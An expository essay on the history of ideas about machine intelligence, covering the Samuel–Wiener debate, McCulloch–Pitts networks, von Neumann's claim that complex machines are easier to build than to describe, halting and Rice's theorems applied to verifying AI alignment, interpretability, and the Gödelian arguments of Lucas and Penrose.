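### What Samuel and Wiener disagreed about

Much of the disagreement between Samuel and Wiener was about the meaning of "intention". Both held that a learning program's behaviour follows from its instructions and its experience, and both expected programs to revise their own methods, and then their methods of revision. They also knew that Samuel had not chosen the weights his checkers program used to beat him. Samuel called the result the working out of the programmer's intentions, while Wiener called it originality, and no experiment with the program could show that either was right.

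Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether designers still understand what their machines are doing. Wiener thought that with programming of this kind, designers lose "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Samuel denied it. He could print out and inspect the 16 active weights in his own program, so he was right about that program if understanding it after the game is enough, but Wiener was right if designers have to understand it during the game.

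Samuel treated neural networks as a possible exception to his argument. They consist of many simple connected elements adjusted by training, and the designer does not know the final connections. Samuel noted that the largest ones anyone could build in 1960 were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. If practical machines of this type appeared, he wrote, people would need to look at the implications more closely than he or Wiener had. Neural networks have since become the standard way of building AI systems.

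They also disagreed about danger. Samuel's main argument was that a machine cannot turn against us because it has no will. This answers only one part of Wiener's paper, which compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters and concluded that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". The broom, the bottle factory and the war game cause harm by carrying out their instructions exactly, which requires no will. Wiener's warning rests partly on Samuel's own principle that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, since that principle implies that a war machine will have no concern for national survival unless somebody put it in.

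The remaining disagreement is over how likely and how serious such mistakes are. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Popular coverage treated Wiener as an alarmist with unusual credentials. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he came across as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*.

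After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an article Wiener had written in 1952. He described Wiener's later concern as "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". Computers had done a great deal of good over the previous two decades, which supported Samuel's view. But they were not yet doing the things Wiener feared most, so that experience could not show whether he was wrong about them.

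The drafts show that Wiener and Samuel held similar views on the source of the danger. In 1952 Wiener had written that machines threaten us through "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not through an independent will. In one version of his comments, Samuel (1981) wrote that this conclusion was still valid. He objected to people who blamed the computer "for man's failings". Wiener's later examples also involve human failings, since the apprentice, the factory owner and the generals all failed to say what they wanted.

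### Later tests of originality

Philosophers have since tried to make Lovelace's remark more exact. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden distinguished an idea new to the person who has it from one new in history. A schoolchild who rediscovers a theorem is creative only in the first way. Boden also distinguished whether a computer can produce work that seems creative from whether it can really be creative. She thought evidence could answer the first question, but that the second depended partly on a moral decision about what standing to give machines.

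Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter standard in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes if it produces something by a repeatable process, not a hardware fault, and its designer cannot explain how, even with time to study the machine and use everything they know about how it works. Samuel's program would fail, because he could have traced any of its moves to its weights and the games that shaped them. The machines that surprised Turing would fail too, because he could have predicted what they did by calculating more carefully.

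This test does not mistake a designer's haste for the machine's originality, but its verdict depends on how much people understand. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli's *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates this problem. Diffusion models train on existing images, then produce images by removing noise step by step. A model that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training images, yet real models produce new ones.

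Kamb and Ganguli explained this by two limitations of the networks: they process only a small patch of the image at a time, and they treat patches the same way wherever they occur. The networks therefore combine pieces of many training images in new ways. Kamb and Ganguli used these two limitations to derive formulas that closely predicted the images some simple trained networks would produce. Their explanation weakened the case that such a network passes the Lovelace test, although its images are the same.

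Other philosophers look for originality in the maker of a work. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* (2023), Lindsay Brainard allowed that current AI systems may produce new and valuable work. She denied that they are creative in the way people are, because they lack agency and curiosity. Someone could accept her view or Samuel's and still expect machines to produce better and less predictable work than their designers do.

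## Von Neumann on describing, building and predicting complicated machines

Whether designers can foresee what a machine will do depends partly on how complicated it is. Von Neumann suspected that above a certain level of complication, building a machine is easier than describing what it does. He came to this idea through a theorem about nerve cells.

Warren McCulloch, an American psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, published the theorem in 1943. A nerve cell either fires or doesn't, much as a statement is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that logic could describe what nerve cells do, in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Computational Models of Cognitive Science and Mind*. Biophysicists already had mathematical theories of nerve networks, but using logic and computation to explain mental activity was new, according to Piccinini (2004) in *The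 First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*.

### A network of on-off units

The units in the theorem are much simpler than real nerve cells. As von Neumann described them in 1948, each formal neuron has excitatory and inhibitory inputs and a threshold of 1 or 2. If it receives at least as many excitatory pulses as its threshold and no inhibitory pulse, it sends out a pulse one time step later. That pulse can go to any number of neurons, including the one that sent it. A neuron with two excitatory inputs therefore computes "or" if its threshold is 1 and "and" if its threshold is 2.

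One of the sample networks in von Neumann's Illinois lectures has three inputs, a, b and c, and three neurons, α, β and γ. We can give each neuron a threshold of 1. Input a excites α and inhibits β, b excites β and inhibits γ, and c excites γ and inhibits α.

| Inputs that receive a pulse | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|
| a and b | α |
| b and c | β |
| c and a | γ |
| a, b and c | None |

In this network of three neurons, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. This refutes the claim that a mechanism that compares strengths must rank a above c if it ranks a above b and b above c. Some people had used that claim to argue that human behaviour can't come from such a mechanism.

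The same parts can form a network that fires for exactly the input patterns on any finite list, where each pattern is a series of pulses over a fixed stretch of time. Chains of neurons delay the earlier pulses so that the whole pattern arrives at once. For each pattern on the list, a small group of neurons fires only when that pattern arrives. A final neuron, with a threshold of 1, fires if any of these groups does.

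Von Neumann stated the result more broadly, claiming that a finite network of formal neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. This is slightly too strong. For example, someone can completely describe a network that fires whenever it has received as many pulses on input a as on input b since it was switched on. But a network of n neurons has at most 2^n states, so it cannot keep track of an arbitrarily large difference between the two counts. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* accordingly classes these networks as Turing machines without tapes. Burks notes in his commentary on von Neumann's lecture that von Neumann was assuming an unlimited blank tape in addition to the network.

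### What the result settled

People had often claimed that no mechanism could perform a particular function of the nervous system, even if someone described that function completely. Von Neumann said the McCulloch–Pitts result refutes such claims. Anyone who still thinks a human ability is beyond every machine has to argue that nobody could describe it completely.

Von Neumann thought the result left two problems open. The network for a given behaviour might be too large to be practical, and it might not be possible to put every behaviour into words.

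The result also doesn't show that brains work this way. Von Neumann built memories from formal neurons, and even a simple learning circuit. After a pulse on input A had been followed by a pulse on input B 256 times, the circuit responded to A alone. But he doubted that the brain stores memories like this. Human memory was estimated at around 10^16 binary digits, and a memory made of formal neurons would need several neurons for each digit, but the brain has only about 10^10. He concluded that nobody knew where the memory was. When the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó objected at the Hixon Symposium that the McCulloch–Pitts automaton does not remember as a nervous system does, von Neumann largely agreed.

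### From triangles to seeing

Von Neumann used seeing that two things look alike as an example of a behaviour that may be hard to put into words. A triangle with three straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have only their corners marked, or appear only as a shaded patch. The definition can be extended to cover each case, but it gets longer each time and remains unclear about borderline cases.

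Triangles are a tiny fraction of the shapes people can recognise, and recognising shapes is only part of what people do when they look at pictures. Von Neumann mentioned the Rorschach test, in which what people see in an inkblot depends on their whole personality and history. He estimated that a fifth of the brain, or about 2 billion neurons, does nothing but organise what we see. In 1948 he had said there was no way to tell whether a definition of visual analogy would fill thousands of volumes, or millions, or more. He suggested that the simplest definition might be the wiring diagram of the visual brain.

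After the 1948 lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the condition that a behaviour must be put into words. Von Neumann replied that in 10 or 20 years people could probably describe everything the nervous system visibly does, and then draw a network that does the same. He suspected that this network would be much larger than the brain, and possibly "too large to fit into the physical universe". He thought that in that case they would have lost the real problem, which is how a network can do all this within the volume of a skull, on the body's energy supply, and under genetic control.

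A network that recognises patterns by listing them could become extremely large. There are 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, possible pictures made of 100 by 100 black or white dots. Even if only one in 10^2,000 of them looks like a triangle, the list has about 10^1,010 entries, and the network needs a group of neurons for each. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A brain can recognise triangles because it doesn't treat every picture as a separate case.

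Von Neumann's answer to Gerard is hard to reconcile with his lecture. If people could in 20 years describe everything the nervous system does, the description would be much shorter than the millions of volumes he had imagined for vision alone. He seems to have had no settled view on how long such a description would be. When Gerard asked whether he meant that there are problems nobody has formulated, he said only that there may be some that "cannot be formulated with our present logical techniques".

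### Easier to build than to predict

In Illinois, von Neumann generalized from the example. He said that it is easier to describe what a simple object does than to build it, but that working out what a complicated object can do is always "one order of magnitude harder" than making it.

A doorbell is a simple object in this sense, since "it rings when you press the button" is much shorter than its wiring diagram. For the opposite case, consider a program that tries all whole numbers in turn and stops if it finds a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A programmer can write it in a few lines. To say whether it will ever stop, one has to settle Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. (It never stops.)

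Turing had proved in 1936 that no general method can answer all questions of this kind. Suppose there were a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p would stop if it ran on x. We could then use H to write another program, Z, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

1. Z uses H to find out whether p would stop if it ran on its own text.
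2. If H reports that p would stop, Z goes into an endless loop.
3. If H reports that p would not stop, Z stops.

When Z is run on its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

Burks proves the theorem in a form closer to Richard's paradox. He lists all the machines that print binary digits forever, and imagines a machine whose nth digit is the opposite of the nth digit printed by the nth machine on the list. This machine would also print digits forever, but it differs from every machine on the list, so it can't exist. If there were a test for halting, we could use it to pick out the machines for the list and then build the impossible machine, so there is no such test.

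Von Neumann said the result shows that no automaton can predict how many steps another automaton will take to solve a problem it can solve. Taken literally, this is wrong, because if we know that a machine will finish, we can run it and count the steps. Burks repairs the statement by including machines that may never finish. A method that gave the number of steps for machines that finish, and zero for the rest, would also let us determine which ones finish, and Turing showed that no method can do that.

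### Gödel's letter

Von Neumann also appealed to Kurt Gödel, the Austrian logician who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. (The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later used this work to argue that minds can do more than machines.) Von Neumann credited Gödel with a theorem that the description of an object belongs to a higher logical type than the object and is therefore infinitely longer. He admitted that he was "twisting a logical theorem a little".

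Burks knew of no such theorem. He considered two candidates, but both seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Gödel's 1931 proof gives each formula a code number, which can serve as its description, but that number can sometimes be described in fewer symbols than the formula contains. In 1936, Gödel had shown that going up a level to a stronger system makes some proofs enormously shorter. Burks wrote to Gödel to ask what von Neumann had meant.

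Gödel replied that he had never discussed the matter with von Neumann and could only guess which theorem he meant. He thought it was probably the theorem that no language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had published the theorem in 1933, and Gödel had stated it in lectures in 1934. It implies that a full account of a language needs concepts more abstract than those the language contains. But Gödel agreed with Burks that it implies nothing about length, and that the lower-level description may well be the longer one.

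Gödel then suggested a better argument, based on the universal Turing machine. Its rules fit on a page, but no procedure predicts everything it will do. A complete description of its behaviour would therefore have to list every case, and the list would be infinite. Gödel pointed out that this holds only if a description counts as complete when it lets us decide every question about the behaviour. He thought von Neumann might have seen this machine as the extreme case of a pattern also found in finite machines, whose behaviour can take longer to describe than their rules.

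Von Neumann extended proven theorems about truth and halting to the length of descriptions of finite objects, such as brains, but only by analogy. Anyone with enough time can use a network's wiring diagram to work out how it will respond to any input. The diagram plus instructions for reading it is therefore a description of the network's behaviour, so the shortest description can't be much longer than the diagram. Descriptions become enormously longer only if we require a list of answers instead, like the one with 10^3,010 pictures. The part of his claim that survives is a conjecture that some behaviour has no description much shorter than the machine that produces it.

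### Machines built to be predictable

The halting theorem also limits what designers can check. Suppose we want a test that tells us whether any given program answers "4" when asked for 2 + 2. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we could write a new program that first runs p on x and then, if p stops, answers "4" to every question. The new program passes the test only if p stops, so the test would solve the halting problem. The American mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general test exists for any property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that anyone can check, for example, whether a machine has at most 100 states.

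These theorems rule out a method of prediction that works for every program, but they don't make any particular program unpredictable. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine can include a universal computer, yet Burks could show from the design that the machine would complete its cycle.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend that designers build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of testing finished programs of unknown structure. A neural network whose signals run straight from input to output always finishes, because it does a fixed number of calculations. A designer can then add a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The guarantee of finishing may fail if someone runs the network in a loop, as in an agent that keeps acting until its own output signals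 that the task is finished. A fixed limit on the number of steps ensures that the loop ends.

Real computers have finite memories, so the halting theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A machine with M binary digits of memory has 2^M states. If it is still running after 2^M steps without new input, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Checking for this takes a computer with about twice the memory, not the much bigger one that Melo and colleagues say it would need, because the checker only has to imitate the machine and count its steps. The obstacle is time, because a machine with even 300 binary digits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states.

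Gumbau Mezquita objects that the guarantee covers only one fixed machine. A system that rewrites its own program may turn into a different one, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary rewriting will preserve a given property. That follows from Rice's theorem, but a designer doesn't have to allow arbitrary rewriting, and could let the system change its network but not its filter or step limit. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but this doesn't show that designers can't impose them.

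The filter has to contain a definition of an acceptable output, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing this definition is the main practical difficulty. A filter that lets through only pictures of triangles would need the definition that von Neumann thought might never end.

### Recognition without a definition

Engineers now build machines that recognise triangles, faces and handwriting without writing a definition of them. They start with a neural network, whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. A training program gives the network labelled pictures and repeatedly changes the weights slightly to make the correct labels more likely. The finished network often recognises pictures that were not in the training set.

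These networks confirm the practical part of von Neumann's conjecture, because it proved easier to produce a machine that recognises objects than to define what it recognises. They also fit on ordinary computers, so a network that recognises objects can be much smaller than the one he imagined in his answer to Gerard.

McCulloch told the Hixon Symposium that he envied von Neumann for having a blueprint of what his machines were supposed to do and how. He said psychiatrists had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine" and needed its wiring diagram. The engineers who train a neural network have its complete wiring diagram, including the value of every weight, but they often can't say how it recognises a face. If the visual brain really is the simplest description of what it does, having that description might not help anyone understand it.

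Such a network may, however, have a description much shorter than its list of weights. One possibility is to describe how it learned. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same pictures and training program, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, and both train identical copies of the network on each label as it arrives. The higher the probability the network gave a label beforehand, the fewer binary digits are needed to send it. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and the trained network, so the total number of digits sent must somehow include a description of the network.

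*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this idea rigorous. The description length of the trained weights is at most the number of binary digits used to send all the labels, minus the number that would have been needed if the sender and receiver had used the finished network from the beginning. For example, if a million labels took 4 million digits to send and would have taken 1 million with the finished network, the weights have a description of at most 3 million digits. If the network has 25 million weights of 32 digits each, a plain list of them takes 800 million.

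The figures in this example are invented, and the short description is useful only to someone who has the pictures and the training program. That person can use it to reconstruct the network, but it doesn't describe what the network detects in a picture. Von Neumann was asking for something closer to a definition.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. It measures the model's complexity by the length of its shortest exact description, so this result is close to true by definition. The result doesn't rule out a definition that is both simple and exact, because the shortest exact description can be much shorter than the list of weights, as it is for a network with a million weights that all equal 0.5.

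*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a method for finding shorter descriptions of a trained network by splitting its weights into components. The components should reproduce the network faithfully, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A network may therefore need a long description overall but only a short one for each input. Von Neumann made a similar distinction in 1948, when he said people can always describe each element of a behaviour, but perhaps not the whole. The method defines a good short description but doesn't guarantee that every network has one.

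*Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* used image-recognition networks to predict scanner measurements of brain activity. In several parts of the visual cortex, compressed networks made better predictions than the full ones. One kind of compression removed some of the network's feature-detecting filters, so a simpler network than the full one may be enough to model those parts of the brain. But a scanner measures the combined activity of many neurons at each point, so a model can predict the measurements well and still leave out most of what the individual neurons do.

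Kamb and Ganguli's formulas for simple image-making networks also show that a machine can have a short description even if nobody wrote one when designing it. Such examples count against the conjecture for particular networks, but not for the visual brain as a whole. The conjecture is easier to refute than to confirm, because a single shorter description would refute it. Confirming it requires showing that no shorter program produces the same behaviour. The halting theorem implies that no general method can do this, because some of the shorter programs may run forever without anyone being able to tell.

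## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds exceed machines

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew a bolder conclusion from Gödel's work than von Neumann did. They argued that people can recognise truths of arithmetic that no machine can prove, however complicated it is. If they are right, a line of self-reproducing machines could grow more complicated forever and never match its human designers in this respect.

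### The sentence that a system cannot prove

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent, so it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- A machine can list F's axioms.
- F contains a certain amount of arithmetic, including addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

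Every such system leaves at least one sentence of arithmetic undecided, which means that F proves neither the sentence nor its negation.

All three conditions are necessary. An inconsistent system proves every sentence. A system that took every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would leave nothing undecided, but no machine could list its axioms. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, as Koellner (2018) notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, and the theorem doesn't rule this out because the geometry can't express enough arithmetic.

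*On Godel's treatment of the undecidable in 1931* (2024) describes Gödel's unpublished short version of the construction. It starts with a list of all of F's formulas that have a gap for a number, such as "x is even", labelled P₁(x), P₂(x) and so on. Filling each formula's gap with its position on the list gives the sentences P₁(1), P₂(2) and so on. F proves some of these sentences and not others.

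A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a machine can check it. If we code strings as numbers, "F does not prove sentence number x of this series" becomes a statement about whole numbers, which F can express. This formula therefore has its own place on the list, say position k. Filling its gap with k gives F's Gödel sentence, G, which is true if and only if F does not prove G.

The number k both identifies a formula and fills the gap in that formula, much as von Neumann's constructor uses one tape in two ways. Richard's paradox depends on a similar trick, but G involves no contradiction because it concerns what F proves, not what is true.

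Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a calculation that can be carried out in F, so F would also prove that G is provable. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore does not prove G, so G is true. Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to show that F does not prove the negation of G either. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

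F can carry out most of this reasoning itself, since it can prove the sentence "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible for a consistent system. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorem refutes the view that minds are machines. His reasoning runs as follows:

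1. A machine has a limited number of parts, kinds of operation and initial assumptions. The truths of arithmetic it can produce are therefore the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, G, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So she can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of her mind.
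5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone specifies, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Lucas needed to show only one difference between minds and machines, and he did not claim that people are better than machines overall. He admitted that the question on which the machine fails is "rather niggling, even trivial", and that machines outdo people in other ways.

Turing had already replied in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas answered that he didn't have to, because the debate is like a game in which the mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and he then finds a sentence it cannot prove. The mechanist can add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the new machine has a new Gödel sentence. She can even build in a unit that keeps adding Gödel sentences. But the unit must follow a finite rule, so a person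 who takes that rule into account can construct a Gödel sentence for the machine and its unit together.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that everyone else's mind exceeds his. The parallel with Gödel's sentence is imperfect, because Whiteley's sentence isn't arithmetical, but it suggests that being unable to consistently assert a sentence about oneself need not imply general inferiority.

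### Do we know that we are consistent?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had attacked step 3 in 1960, in response to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Using Gödel's reasoning, a person can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. If F is complicated enough to match a human mathematician, she probably has no way to find out.

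It can be hard to tell whether even a short formal system is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It can be added as an axiom to Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for whole numbers. If the conjecture is false, some even number is an exception, and the new system can prove this by calculation and so contradict itself. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Anyone who can tell whether this system is consistent can therefore tell whether the conjecture is true. Koellner makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He adds that no machine could correctly judge the consistency of every system, so Lucas would be assuming his conclusion if he took as a premise that people can.

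According to Lucas, Putnam also suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Such a machine could produce any sentence, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake, withdraw one of the two claims when they notice, and aren't willing to assert everything. He thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because Gödel's theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system.

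That is a fair description of how careful people behave, but it doesn't establish that their beliefs are consistent. Lucas himself mentions that informal set theory, which seemed like common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction. Even someone who is justified in believing that they are consistent can infer nothing from this about a particular program, unless they already know that the program matches their own mind.

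Lucas also claimed that Gödel's results would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself, but this claim needs qualifying. Consider a machine that asserts every sentence of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is something it can check for each number, and withdraws a sentence if it finds an exception. G has this form, since it amounts to "no number is the code of a proof of G". The machine will therefore never withdraw the Gödel sentence of a consistent system, and it will eventually withdraw every false sentence of this form. No formal system proves exactly the sentences that the machine never withdraws, so step 1 fails for it.

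The drawback is that the machine can never determine which of its present assertions will last. *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024) extends the second incompleteness theorem to certain machines that can retract their assertions. Such a machine still cannot establish a strengthened form of consistency for the statements it ultimately keeps.

### When a machine stops being a machine

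Lucas accepted that machines might have a critical size, as in Turing's comparison with atomic piles. A sufficiently complicated machine might become unpredictable even in principle and answer Gödel's question correctly. But Lucas said it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". He used "machine" to mean something whose behaviour follows from its construction and the initial state of its parts, apart from random choices between fixed alternatives. He said that people who built such a thing would have a way to bring minds into the world besides having children.

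This answer saves the argument by conceding the point most people care about. People who ask whether a machine can equal a human mind usually want to know whether engineers could build something that does. Lucas allowed that they might, and denied only that the result should be called a "machine".

A device that follows rules and is consistent has a Gödel sentence, however complicated it is. Unpredictable behavior doesn't show that the device has stopped following rules, because even a short program can behave in ways that no general method predicts.

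A machine above von Neumann's complexity threshold can build machines more complicated than itself, but fixed rules still determine everything it does, so it remains a machine in Lucas's sense. Gödel's theorem also has a threshold, the amount of arithmetic a system must contain. This threshold is very low, and seven short axioms are enough to reach it. A consistent system above it stays incomplete however many axioms a machine adds.

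### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel did not think that his theorem proved what Lucas later claimed. In a lecture of 1951 he drew a weaker conclusion about an ideal mathematician, who makes no mistakes and has unlimited time. At least one of these must hold:

- No machine produces exactly the theorems that she could prove.
- Some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that she could never settle them by any proof.

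Suppose the first claim is false, so that some machine produces exactly the mathematician's theorems. These are all true, so the machine's system is consistent and fails to prove some true sentence of arithmetic. It doesn't prove the sentence's negation either, because the negation is false. Since the mathematician proves exactly what the machine proves, she can neither prove nor disprove the sentence. The sentence is then absolutely unsolvable, and the second claim is true.

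Gödel believed the first claim and rejected the second. According to *Kurt Gödel and the Logic of Concepts* (2024), he thought reason would be "fatally irrational" if it could pose questions it could not answer, but he knew he had not proved this.

Gödel also thought that absolutely unsolvable problems would show that people did not invent mathematics. He argued that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures, since they have only those he gave them. This resembles the assumption behind the claim that machines never surprise their designers. Gödel saw the objection that people build machines whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and replied that people build machines out of given material and do not create them from nothing. His principle therefore does not support the idea that a machine's designer must know everything it will do.

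In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas by developing a possibility that Gödel had noticed. Gödel's theorem does not rule out that a person is a machine, but if she is one, she cannot know both which machine she is and that it makes no mistakes. If she knew both, she could work out the machine's Gödel sentence and prove it, which is impossible because she is that machine and it cannot prove the sentence.

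A lottery has the same structure. Someone can know that one of the tickets will win without there being any ticket that she knows will win. Similarly, the ideal mathematician might know that some machine matches her without being able to pick it out. Koellner sets out formal results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson that confirm this. They use a system of axioms in which the ideal mathematician knows all the truths of logic, draws every valid inference, proves only truths, and knows what she has proved:

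| Claim | Status in this system |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what she can prove | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| She knows that some machine does so | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that she knows does so | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

Gödel's conclusion is a theorem of the system, but Lucas's is not, because otherwise the first row of the table would be contradictory. To give Lucas every advantage, Koellner made the mathematician so powerful that most of the logical truths she knows contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe.

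### Penrose's second attempt

Penrose, who had made the self-reproducing wooden blocks with his father, took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His conclusion was that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truths (an algorithm is sound if it produces only truths). Benacerraf could agree, because the algorithm might be sound without anyone being able to know it. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose therefore offered a new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect a program and judge it sound:

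1. Suppose that I am F, in the sense that F proves exactly what I can prove in principle.
2. I know that my own methods of proof are sound.
3. If I am F, it follows that F is sound. The system F′, which consists of F with "I am F" as an extra axiom, is then sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. I have just derived this sentence from the supposition that I am F. But F′ proves everything I can derive from that supposition, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, which no sound system can do.
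6. So I am not F.

This argument is much stronger than Lucas's version. The reasoner doesn't have to study F, because she transfers her confidence in herself to F for the sake of argument. Since F can be any system, she seems to have shown that she is not a machine. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

Step 2 is the weak point, as the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence" shows. If I proved it, it would be false, and I know that I prove only truths, so I cannot prove it. The sentence is therefore true, and I have just proved it. This contradiction arises without any mention of machines. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the fault lies in assuming we know ourselves to be sound, meaning that we prove only truths. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds a related fault. Penrose's argument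 seems to apply the notions of truth and provability without restriction to sentences that contain those notions, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either block his reasoning or bring in extra assumptions.

Logicians have since looked for a consistent setting in which the argument works. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses the system DTK, which allows truth and provability to apply to sentences about themselves under certain conditions. DTK can prove Gödel's conclusion but can neither prove nor refute either half of it, and Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK.

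Corradini and Galvan (2022) dispute this diagnosis in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They argue that the two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if we interpret the formulas as being about arithmetic, but they still find the argument partly inconclusive. According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of Penrose's argument. The paper offers a theory in which his general strategy gives a sound argument, but finds the result implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory. The dispute is now about which rules for "true" and "provable" to accept, which Gödel's theorem does not settle.

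### Descendants that prove more than their parents

Von Neumann left open what would make one machine in a line of descent better than another, and theorem-proving provides one exact standard. A machine improves on its parent if it can prove everything its parent can and something more.

The logician John Myhill showed that a machine can have an endless line of descendants that improve in this sense. He published the result in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), which Burks reprinted in *Essays on Cellular Automata*. One way to obtain such a machine is to start with von Neumann's constructor and let D consist of a list of axioms, a unit that derives theorems from them, and a unit that extends the list. The machine then reproduces as follows:

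1. The extending unit reads the axioms on the tape and works out their Gödel sentence, which takes only a mechanical procedure.
2. It adds this sentence to the list of axioms on the tape.
3. B copies the extended tape, and A builds the offspring from it.
4. The offspring proves theorems from the longer list, then extends the list again for its own offspring.

The self-printing program needs only a small change to behave in the same way:

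```
axioms = ['F']
phi = 'axioms += ["G%d" % len(axioms)]; print("axioms =", axioms); print("phi =", repr(phi)); print(phi)'
axioms += ["G%d" % len(axioms)]; print("axioms =", axioms); print("phi =", repr(phi)); print(phi)
```

This program prints a copy of itself whose list is `['F', 'G1']`. When someone runs the copy, it prints another whose list is `['F', 'G1', 'G2']`, and so on. The labels stand in for Gödel sentences, which a full program would have to compute.

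If the first machine's axioms are all true, so is every Gödel sentence that its descendants add. Each descendant can therefore prove a truth that its parent could not. This improvement doesn't depend on mutation or selection. It also barely lengthens the shortest description of the machines, since anyone can reconstruct the thousandth descendant from the first machine and the number 1,000. The improvement doesn't surprise the designer, who planned the whole series.

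The line of machines also has a limit. Since the first machine determines every later one, a single program can simulate the whole line. It runs the first machine for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, and prints every theorem that any of them proves. These theorems form a formal system with its own Gödel sentence, which no machine in the line will ever prove.

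Random mutation could add the missing sentence to a descendant's axioms, but it could equally add the sentence's negation, which is false. Selection against machines that contradict themselves would not remove descendants with the false axiom, because neither addition leads to a contradiction.

### Beyond the infinite line

A designer can add the missing sentence herself and start a new line from there. In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing studied how far this can go. He numbered the stages with ordinals, which continue beyond the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Stage ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages, and stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent.

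Turing found that for every true sentence of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is something a machine can check, some version of stage ω + 1 proves it. The result relies on a trick in how one specifies the stages, so it isn't really a way around Gödel's theorem.

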